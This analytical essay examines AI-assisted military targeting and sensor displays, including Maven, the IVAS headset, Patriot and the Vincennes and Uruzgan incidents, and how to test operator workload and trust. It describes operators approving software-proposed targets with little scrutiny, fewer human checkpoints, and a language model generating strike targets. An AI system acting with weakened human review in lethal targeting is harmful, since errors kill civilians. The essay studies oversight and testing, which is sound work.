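One officer told Manson about agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) identifies the officer as an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came round, and who could see little of why the software had flagged each target.

The rhythm could be a sign of overload, if the targets arrived too fast to check, or of trust, if the officer had stopped checking because the software was usually right. It could also mean that the earlier stages had filtered the targets so well that there was little left to reject. When the queue was short, an overloaded officer would slow down and catch more mistakes, while one who trusted the software would keep the same pace. Only an independent check of the accepted targets could show whether the filtering was good, and good filtering would itself encourage the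 officer to trust the software.

The officer's history suggests trust in the system, since sceptics usually come to trust a system by using it. The system showed no reasons for its output, so any check must have relied on the image or on other reports. The officer could still have been overloaded.

The number of acceptances would not show how carefully an operator checks targets either. Suppose that 4 of 200 proposed targets are wrong. An operator who accepts everything will record 200 acceptances, and one who checks carefully and catches three of the mistakes will record 197. These totals are almost identical, although the first operator let through four times as many errors.

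How much those errors matter depends on who checks next. According to The Verge, the XVIII Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps of the process. It now has them at two, the decision to act and the action itself, and a person supervises the machine at a third. An operator can accept a candidate quickly if another analyst will review it, but not if this is the last careful check before a strike.

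An official told Manson that the US could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000 with this technology, and up to 5,000 once it included large language models. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds. With two officers on duty at all times, each would have about 35 seconds per target, and with 40, each would have more than 11 minutes, so the daily total alone doesn't show whether reviewers are overloaded.

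A well-filtered queue can still omit a fact the operator needs. On the first day of the 2026 US assault on Iran, US forces struck a girls' school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The Verge reports that the site had once belonged to a naval base, but was listed online as a school and had playgrounds visible in satellite images. The historian Kevin Baker blames people who failed to update a database and others who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. His argument suggests that adding the word "school" to the target's entry would have helped more than removing clutter from it, though it does not establish that Maven's software selected the school.

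Manson sees a precedent in the 1999 US strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US attributed to an outdated map. Someone had doubts about the target and tried to telephone, but could not reach anyone in time. Connected software could pass on such doubts faster, but it could also speed a wrong target through the process before anyone had doubts.

### Drone wingmen, counter-drone teams and headsets

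General Cropsey's warning about drowning pilots in data, reported by Trevithick, is a forecast when applied to drone wingmen, which the US Air Force expects to begin using around the end of the decade. However, Cropsey also said that the mental load on operators in general was already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything asked of them in real time.

Cropsey is not a neutral source, because his office buys aircraft and software and his remedy is more technology. But his admission that a major programme has an unsolved problem is more credible, since an acquisition official has little to gain from making it. He also wants pilots to decide faster. A display can speed them up by making the evidence easier to understand or by leaving out evidence that would have made them hesitate. His advice to make the mistakes in simulators first would help show which of these a display is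 doing, if hesitating was right in some of the simulated missions.

Manufacturers describe the same problem as an opportunity. Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* that BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet display for pilots who will direct swarms of drones while flying. The company expects pilots' workload to grow. Tests are needed to show whether the helmet would reduce that workload or only move more of it into the pilot's view.

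Officers who work on defence against drones have complained more about people and units that cannot use the data than about full screens. Project Flytrap, a series of exercises in Europe, involved soldiers from the US, Australia, Poland and the UK. After five months, its leaders' preliminary findings included that senior officers need training in data (Defense One, *Senior officers need more data training, Army counterdrone exercise suggests*, 2025). More than a year later, Myers reported that many units were still not built to use more data (*The Army wants its units to use more data*, 2026).

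A later phase of Flytrap worked on connecting the sensors. The U.S. Army's *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5* describes a system that sends radar, optical, infrared and acoustic data into one shared environment. The work also let the Army check early whether vendors' products could connect and perform as claimed.

Connecting sensors can create clutter unless software also merges their reports. If four sensors each track the same five drones, the map shows 20 symbols without merging and five with perfect merging. Software that merges reports too readily may show two drones flying close together as one, leaving four symbols. The Army's account concerns the connections, which are necessary but not sufficient for a good map.

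The best official evidence is on soldiers' headsets, because the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, observed a trial of one. The headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft developed for the Army, combined night vision, navigation and a shared map in a see-through display. In mid-2022, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three firing ranges, by day and by night.

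DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that a company of soldiers accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing equipment than with the IVAS headset. On the range where soldiers moved in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea or eyestrain. Their reasons for disliking IVAS included poor performance in low light, poor display quality, unreliability, limited peripheral vision and an inability to tell friend from foe.

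That list does not include too much information. A headset that cannot distinguish friend from foe arguably shows too little, and a narrow field of view can hide a threat however few labels it contains. The trial also gave some support to the idea behind the display. Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes the test report as saying that, according to leaders and soldiers, the latest version "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements". Soldiers may therefore have wanted the map but not the headset. The comparison is rough because it covers only three missions and one company, and the hardware was too poor for the trial to show how many labels a good headset should display.

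A later edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the Army cancelled an April 2025 assessment of version 1.2, the planned improvement, and stopped testing, producing and fielding the system. Chomsky's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage* reports that the Army is withdrawing the headsets it has.

Two companies are competing to supply the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril has developed another headset, while a startup called Rivet has chosen smart glasses and delivered 70 prototypes, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier giving orders to an AI agent that then commands robots and drones. That could save the soldier from watching many separate displays, but it would also put another layer of software between the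 soldier and the evidence. DOT&E has left coverage of the new program to future annual reports, so there are no official test results yet for evaluating this idea.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Accident investigators can question crews and replay recordings to compare what a screen showed with what people believed. The best-known cases predate modern AI. The computers on the USS *Vincennes* and in Patriot batteries followed rules that engineers had written, and in the Uruzgan air strike people did the detection themselves. These cases are useful for studying how people handle information under pressure, but they provide no evidence of how well a neural network detects a tank.

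On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer its warnings. After learning of the possible threat, the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

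According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, the crew's large screens showed the aircraft but not its speed or altitude, which an officer had to call up on a smaller screen. The captain therefore depended on others to relay these figures.

Operators aboard the USS Vincennes reported the altitude of Iran Air Flight 655 correctly until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. One operator then reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others supported this report, though perhaps not independently. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

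The ship may also have attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. Transponders answer a radio query with a coded reply, and one or two replies suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield. This area did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so somebody had to move it by hand as the airliner flew on. The "F-14" label was false, and the captain could not have known from it that the reply might have come from an aircraft still near the runway.

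More context might not have helped. The airliner took off 27 minutes later than any scheduled civilian departure, so a timetable on the screen could have made it look more suspicious. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier aircraft example, where the radio item was accurate but misleading on its own.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation. He found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate, but he wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended putting the vital data on the large screen so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also recommended examining whether that screen could show if an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending".

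The last proposal would add a word to the display but make it easier to read. A single altitude does not show whether an aircraft is climbing, so someone has to remember the previous figure and compare the two while gunboats are attacking. With the added word, the operator could read the answer directly, as may have happened with the fuller search display in Wang and Lau's experiment.

But Crowe also thought the altitude error was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because the aircraft was still approaching, still silent, and low enough to attack. If Crowe was right, the word "ascending" would have had almost no value that day, because it would not have changed the action. It might still have been decisive in another encounter. Crowe was also defending the captain's decision, so he had reason to play down any single error.

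The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* disputed the idea that the display was at fault. According to the editorial, the *Vincennes*'s screens clearly showed the correct information, at least one other US ship nearby interpreted the same data correctly, and some of the *Vincennes* crew saw what they expected to see. This is a strong objection to blaming the screens alone, but operators can more easily see what they expect when a display makes them look in two places and work out a trend. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci took both views seriously and announced changes to the displays and psychological tests for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

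### Patriot, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting it.

Patriot's software compared each track's flight path with preset criteria and displayed a symbol for the type of object it inferred. The crew who fired on the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to act. In the F/A-18 case, the software had classed the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

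In the Tornado case, the battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace rather than having too crowded a screen. Britain's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

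In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot as a whole. It criticised the system for identifying friendly aircraft poorly and sharing too little information with other units. It also found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

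Patriot crews had a sparse, incomplete display. A missile symbol is quick to read, but it does not show how closely the track matched the criteria for a missile, or what else might have matched them. Under a real missile attack, a crew might have no time for such details, which is why designers favoured automation.

The board also noted that Patriot's radars rarely observed enemy targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, software that misclassified one in a million would still mistake three friendly aircraft for missiles. Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in the campaign. Crews could therefore have had good reason to doubt a missile symbol even if the software almost never misclassified an aircraft.

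### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for hours. Its crew in Nevada watched the video and spoke by radio to a US special forces team on the ground, while screeners in Florida watched the same video and sent typed messages.

The screeners reported possible children. The crew questioned this, and later messages described adolescents instead. The ground commander, who relied on the crew's account, came to believe that the vehicles carried fighters preparing to attack his team.

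Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, concluded that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles. He blamed command posts for failing to supply the analysis the commander needed, and the Predator crew for reporting inaccurately and ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless.

Overload became the more familiar explanation after Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported on the case in *The New York Times* in January 2011. Officials told them that the crew had failed to focus on the reports of children amid all the other data. The crew had to follow the video while taking part in dozens of typed and spoken exchanges.

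The two explanations call for different displays. If the crew lost track of a message, the display could keep "possible children" beside the video until somebody resolved it. But the crew disputed some of the messages, so they had noticed at least those. A more prominent message would not necessarily have persuaded people who already thought they were watching fighters. Sending the message directly to the ground commander, rather than through the crew, might have helped more because it could have preserved the screeners' doubt.

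### Hindsight and missing records

Investigators know which of the crew's information turned out to matter. On the *Vincennes*, altitude looks crucial because the airliner was climbing. Before the ship fired, altitude was one reading among many, and the captain was also dealing with gunboats, a jammed gun, a helicopter that had come under fire and an Iranian patrol aircraft. A display designed afterwards to make altitude obvious might obscure whatever matters in the next encounter.

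Early accounts can also be wrong about what was on the screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statements with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
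| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Transponder | Signals from an F-14 | No evidence of military signals |

Every error in the first account made the airliner seem more threatening. These may have been honest mistakes by the crew, passed up the chain of command. But a study based on that account would have found no display problem, because the screens would apparently have shown an attacking fighter. Recordings revealed the errors, but few journonalists see recordings from a system such as Maven. Its budget is classified, and for years reporters have been unable to obtain its records through freedom of information requests. As Kraus notes, readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view.

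Investigators also have little reason to examine uneventful watches. Suppose they found cluttered displays in eight of ten accidents. If displays were also cluttered on eight of ten uneventful watches, clutter would not help explain the accidents. If only two of ten were cluttered, an accident would be 16 times as likely on a cluttered watch as on an uncluttered one. The accident reports would be the same in both cases. Reports of successes have a similar defect, because people are more likely to retell the story of the person in the bushes than to describe hours of flickering boxes around trees.

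People who build a system have reasons to describe it favorably. In 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. This may be true, but supporting it would require running the software on the recorded video, counting everything else it marked, and finding out whether a crew who did not know the outcome would have noticed the civilians in time.

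## Testing a display under realistic workload

A test can compare two displays under the same events, whereas an accident report describes one display in one accident. A test can also include the uneventful watches that investigators rarely examine. Much of this has been in US guidance for testers since 2024.

### What the guidance asks of testers

CDAO's 2024 guidance on human systems integration tells testers to judge completeness against the task. At the checkpoint, they would list what the operator needs to know to stop the right person, then see whether the display supplies it. They would give the display no credit for labeling the comb. Testers should then try the information on representative users in developmental tests, while engineers can still change the design, and again in operational tests. In the operational tests, they should also measure whether users understand the information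 during realistic spikes in workload.

CDAO concedes that existing questionnaires about information quality suit combat systems poorly. Better questionnaires would help identify some problems, such as ambiguous symbols. But operators can't say whether a display was complete if they don't know what the software left out, so someone who knows the whole scenario has to judge completeness.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats this advice in a table of 13 topics. Other entries also apply to crowded displays. Testers should measure workload in both normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits, and should judge training by its effect on representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. Testers should also measure situational awareness by more than users' own reports, though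 the table advises planners not to promise this without the resources to do it. That caveat is realistic, but it gives a programme short of money a reason to drop one of the measures most likely to expose a bad display.

The table mentions workload spikes only under operational testing, when changing the design is expensive. Testers could add them sooner. In extracts from a 2020 instruction, the Department of Defense (2023) says that planning "will include" developmental tests in which actual operators carry out end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment, partly to collect data on the interface. A ten-minute spike would fit easily into such a scenario.

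Testers still have to decide how big a realistic spike is. An average from an exercise is a poor guide, because average alarm rates in control rooms can hide floods of alarms. The busiest ten minutes of several recorded missions would be a better starting point.

### How much of this is binding

The guidebooks are advisory, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that it "is not a directive". It excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and therefore most of the labels, maps and recommendations that might overload an operator. It does cover drone wingmen, but says that for these the department does not yet have comprehensive or mature measures of how people and autonomous systems work together.

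The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) binds operational testers. It applies the general duties in the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) to AI. Testers must evaluate usability, how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The list also includes workload, defined there as "how much work the system can handle". A tester could satisfy that item by feeding the computer 1,000 tracks without overloading the operator. Conscientious testers would examine the operator's workload anyway, under usability or teamwork, but the list doesn't require them to test a spike in that workload.

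The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It therefore does not cover language models, although they may write the summaries that an operator reads. This gap is no longer minor, because *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

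A January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to faster use of AI and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. Congress requires operational testing of major programmes, but department policy sets the details about usability and workload, so the board could probably waive them.

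Someone has to find out whether a new display is better than the old one, and a display that adds information could easily turn out not to be. There is still a reasonable case for moving quickly, because soldiers keep using the old display while testers study the new one, and if the new one is better, the delay leads to deaths.

Oversight is also understaffed. By February 2026, the office that oversees the department's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI at that time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office.

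### What to measure

Detection and correct decisions show whether a display works. Most other measures help to explain why it does or doesn't.

Testers should count the important objects that operators find, counting labelled and unlabelled ones separately because a display can raise one count while lowering the other. They should also count wrong reports, since an operator who reports every truck as a launcher will find all the launchers. These counts require knowing where every target was, which is easy in a simulator, harder on a training range and often impossible in combat.

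Decision time is simple to record but means little without accuracy, because an operator can be fast by guessing. Unfinished trials can also distort the average. Suppose an operator decides in 12 seconds on average in 16 trials and fails to decide within 30 seconds in another four. Leaving out the four gives an average of 12 seconds. Counting them as 30 gives 15.6, which is still too low because those decisions would have taken longer than 30 seconds. If a crowded display causes most of the unfinished trials, leaving them out makes the display seem faster to use than it is.

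A secondary task measures how much spare capacity the main task leaves the operator. For example, the operator might answer radio calls while watching the map, and slower or missed answers suggest that the map requires more attention. But operators may prioritise the calls and neglect the map. Radio calls also rely on hearing, so an operator might answer them well while struggling to read a crowded screen. A task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging real messages, is less likely to distort behaviour than an artificial one.

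The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire that operators complete after a task, with six ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think the task went. Testers often average the ratings, which can hide the problem they are looking for. Ratings of 70, 10, 95, 40, 70 and 45 have the same average as six ratings of 55, but the 95 for time pressure may be the most useful number in the set. Operators also answer from memory, so two minutes of overload may barely affect their rating of an otherwise quiet hour. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, the workload ratings did not reveal the harm from false icons.

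Testers can measure situational awareness by stopping a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "Is the nearest aircraft climbing?" They then compare the answers with the recording. This is more objective than asking people how aware they felt, but it interrupts the work, and testers cannot pause a real flight. It also tests memory, so an operator who never memorised the altitude because they could look it up in one second will fail a question about it.

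Testers can instead ask questions during the scenario, with the screens still visible, and time the replies. They often first ask whether the operator is ready for a question. A slow "yes" suggests high workload, and a slow answer after that suggests the operator did not know the fact or where to find it. This method is fairer to a display that keeps details one keystroke away. However, the questions add to the workload, and asking about an aircraft draws the operator's attention to it.

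With either method, the choice of questions can favour one display. If half the questions concern flight plans, the display that shows flight plans will score higher, whether or not the operator needed them. Testers should therefore draw the questions from the decisions the operator has to make.

Eye tracking can measure how long an operator took to look at a threat or how long they looked at a label, but not whether they understood what was there or noticed something without looking straight at it. Some testers use pupil size as a sign of mental effort, but pupils also respond to screen brightness, which differs between a sparse display and a full one.

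Interviews can reveal what instruments can't, such as that an operator noticed a label but thought it was a fault. However, people reconstruct their reasons afterwards and may be reluctant to criticise equipment their commander likes. Replaying the recording of the test during the interview helps, provided the tester asks what the operator thought at each point before revealing what happened.

### A test of two displays

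Suppose a navy is choosing between two displays for a ship's operator who must decide whether to engage an approaching aircraft. The concise display shows only the core items, and the complete one adds the flight plan and 20 other items. Operators handle some approaches with little else to do, and others while answering constant radio calls and tracking ten more aircraft.

In half of the approaches, the flight plan should reverse the decision that the core items suggest, and in the rest leave it unchanged. With two displays and two levels of workload, that makes eight combinations.

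Every operator uses both displays; half start with one and half with the other. No operator sees the same approach twice, so the testers need pairs of equally difficult approaches. They also train everyone to the same standard on both displays, since operators will otherwise do better on whichever one resembles their old equipment. The percentages of correct decisions below are invented.

| Workload | Does the flight plan change the right decision? | Concise display | Complete display |
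|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 40% | 90% |
| Normal | No | 95% | 94% |
| Peak | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| Peak | No | 90% | 75% |

Some operators with the concise display still get the difficult approaches right, because they hold fire out of caution.

If the navy had tested only approaches where the flight plan changes nothing, the concise display would have outperformed the complete one by 15 percentage points at peak workload. That result was almost guaranteed, because the flight plan, which the concise display hides, could not have helped, and the extra items on the complete display could only take up time. If the navy had tested only approaches where the flight plan is decisive, the complete display would have been better by 30 points, again almost inevitably, because the other operators lacked the one fact they needed.

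A company that sells filters has a reason to prefer the first set of approaches, and one that sells data feeds has a reason to prefer the second. This doesn't require dishonesty, because engineers naturally write scenarios that exercise the feature they have built. The navy should therefore have someone other than these companies choose the approaches, before anyone has seen results from either display.

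With both sets in the test, the navy can work out which display suits the missions it expects. Let $s$ be the share of approaches in which the flight plan changes the right decision. At peak workload, the two displays produce equally many correct decisions when

$$0.30\,s = 0.15\,(1-s)$$

which gives $s = 1/3$. Above one third the complete display is better, and below it the concise one is. At normal workload the same calculation gives about 2 percent. If the flight plan matters in one approach out of ten, the navy should want the complete display on a quiet watch and the concise one during an attack. It could build a display that switches, but would then have to test the switch, because operators can lose track when a layout changes.

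Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose that every mistake where the flight plan matters means firing on a harmless aircraft, at a loss of 100, and every other mistake means sparing a hostile one, at a loss of 60. The break-even share at peak workload then falls from 33 to 23 percent. A single average of all the trials would hide all these choices, because it would reflect the testers' half-and-half mix.

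A drawback of the even mix is that operators who find that the flight plan matters half the time will learn to look at it first, which they might not do at sea. The testers should add some long sessions in which it matters as rarely as they expect it to in service, and a few approaches where the flight plan is misleading, as a timetable might have been on the *Vincennes*.

Adding a third display, with the flight plan one keystroke away, would let the testers see how often operators open the plan when it matters and how long they spend on it otherwise.

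### How many trials it takes

Suppose that operators detect a critical event 90 percent of the time with one display and 80 percent with the other. That means twice as many misses, so a navy would want to know about it. Testers commonly ask for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. They also commonly work at the 5 percent level, which limits to 5 percent the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist. The number of independent trials needed for each display is then about

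$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two detection rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, $n$ is 199.

If the critical event happens once an hour, the navy needs 199 hours of operation with each display, or nearly 400 hours for both, to compare them at one level of workload. Repeating the comparison at the other level brings the total to nearly 800 hours.

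Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Distinguishing 90 percent from 85 percent takes 686 trials per display. Showing that a display's effect depends on workload is also harder. If two displays are equal at 90 percent under normal workload and only one falls to 80 percent at the peak, detecting the change in the gap takes about 338 trials for each of the four combinations of display and workload, or 1,352 in total.

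Operators who repeat the task add to the problem because their trials are not independent. An operator who misses one event because of poor training will probably miss others for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per operator and $\rho$ is the correlation between an operator's results. If each operator does ten trials with one display and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The navy now needs about 378 trials per display and 38 operators for each.

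Having the same operators use both displays can largely keep differences in general skill from obscuring the comparison, since a weak operator will lower both scores. It does not help if some operators do better with the full display and others with the sparse one. The navy then needs to test more operators, because extra trials per operator will not make up for having too few.

Real trials, such as the three-mission comparison of the IVAS headset, are often far smaller. With 20 trials per display, a tester has less than one chance in six of detecting a drop from 90 percent to 80. The tester will probably report "no significant difference", which a programme manager may take to mean that the extra labels do no harm. To show that one display is no worse than another, a tester should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, as in the Swedish mammography trial, and collect enough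 data to rule out anything larger.

### What a simulator can and cannot do

A simulator can produce the critical event every three minutes instead of every hour, so the 199 trials take about ten hours per display. The simulator can also push operators well past overload, which would be dangerous on a real ship, and repeat the same approach exactly with a different display.

But an operator who sees an attack every three minutes will expect the next one. People search differently when targets are common, so the hurried test may make both displays look better than they are and change which one scores higher. Running many simulators at once avoids this. Twenty operators can complete 200 hours of testing in ten hours each, with an attack still arriving about once an hour, but this takes 20 trained people away from their usual jobs.

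A simulator also has to reproduce the software's mistakes. If the detector runs on computer-generated images, it may find tanks more easily than it would in real ones, or mislabel different objects as tanks. The display would then show an unrealistic number of false labels. Recorded sensor imagery solves this, but operators can't point the camera where they like, and choosing where to look may be a large part of their work.

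The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that simulation is not yet ready for testing these systems in realistic missions, and that simulators already approved for older equipment will probably need approval again. For simulators that combine live and virtual elements, its manual focuses this approval on how faithfully they represent the system and its environment. A test of overload depends just as much on whether the simulator loads the operator the way a mission does. For example, an operator in a quiet room may read 40 labels that nobody could read in a moving vehicle.

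A live trial too small to compare two displays can still check the simulator. If operators detected 90 percent of events in the simulator, they should detect about 18 out of 20 in the field. If their true detection rate in the field is also 90 percent and detections are independent, they would detect 14 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time. A result that low would be good reason to distrust the simulator's other results, including its ranking of the displays.

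The live trial should measure the operators' performance as well as the detector's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not reflect its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

### After the display enters service

A test applies to one version of the software, used by operators who have only just learned it. Both will change.

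Updating the model can change how many labels a display shows, even if nobody changes the display's settings. If a designer tested a confidence threshold of 0.7 and the updated model scores everything slightly higher, more labels will pass the threshold. In the earlier threshold example, a shift in scores could take an operator much of the way from about 18 labels to 108. An engineer who checked only the new model's accuracy might miss this and approve the update. After each update, somebody should run the old and new models on the same recordings and compare how many labels reach the screen and how many of those matter.

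Updates may come often, since the Department of War's memorandum calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing once and deploying forever is obsolete for models that change this fast, and that the department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate them. They add that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, so hurried deployment can defeat its own purpose.

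Thirty days could be enough, but only if the crews, simulators and scenarios were ready when the model arrived. Ten operators could then complete the roughly 800 hours in the example in 80 hours each, or two working weeks, not counting repeated trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems similarly advises programmes to keep the test teams and equipment they would normally give up once a system enters service. It also suggests releasing a system to a few users first and agreeing in advance what drop in performance should trigger action.

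Operators change more gradually. They may learn to ignore labels that are usually useless, as nurses and airport screeners do with alarms, or to accept recommendations that are usually right. The same guidebook warns that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and recommends evaluating both the operators and the software after fielding. Logs can reveal some of these changes, but most of the warning signs also have a harmless explanation.

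| What the log records | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shown per minute | The number doubles after an update | The unit has moved to a busier area |
| Time from a label's appearance to a response | It rises month by month | Operators have other, more urgent work |
| Time spent on each recommendation | It falls to under a second | Practice |
| Share of recommendations accepted | It approaches 100 percent | The software has improved |
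| Requests to see hidden items | They almost stop | The filter rarely hides anything useful |
| Threshold and filter settings | Crews abandon the tested settings | Crews know the mission better than the testers did |

Each log entry needs the software version, the time, and a record of what was on the screen and what the filter had hidden. Without that record, an investigator could not tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received it.

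Armed forces need cases with known answers to separate the warning signs from their harmless explanations. They could insert false labels or hidden threats into weekly training sessions, much as airports plant fictional weapons, and count how many each crew catches. If crews accept more of the software's output and still catch the planted mistakes, the software has probably improved, but if they catch fewer, they have probably stopped checking. With 50 crews and one planted case a week, four weeks yield 200 cases, enough to notice a fall from 90 to 80 percent from one month to the next. A single crew would take nearly four years to see that many, so units have to pool their results.

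The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the US Air Force and Space Force, recommends recording the model's behaviour and its input data. It describes self-driving systems that selectively save data when the AI and the driver disagree. A military display could do the same when an operator rejects a label or reports an object that the software missed. This finds useful cases with little effort, but it cannot find an object that the software and the operator both missed, which is the most dangerous case, so somebody also has to review a random sample of scenes where nothing seemed to happen.

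The National Academies also point out that forward units may lack the bandwidth to send data back, which is a problem mainly for imagery. At 200 bytes per label and 100 labels a minute, a log takes up 1.2 megabytes an hour, whereas video at 5 megabits a second takes up more than 2 gigabytes. A unit could send the log at once and keep the video until it returned to base. Reviewers could tell from the log that the number of labels had doubled, but they would need the video to find out what everyone had missed.

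The Department of War's memorandum calls for measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions, and makes those measures the main basis for future funding. Usage is easy to count, but it rises when operators stop checking recommendations and accept them faster, so a programme could receive more funding as its display became less safe. The memorandum also calls for operators' feedback "within days not years", which will catch flickering boxes and confusing symbols but not missed threats.

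The Department of Defense's manual requires a plan for monitoring each system it covers, criteria for when to test again, and support for returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Going back restores the old software within hours, but performance may not recover, because operators who learned to ignore labels under a bad version may keep ignoring them under a good one. Only another test with those operators would show whether they do.
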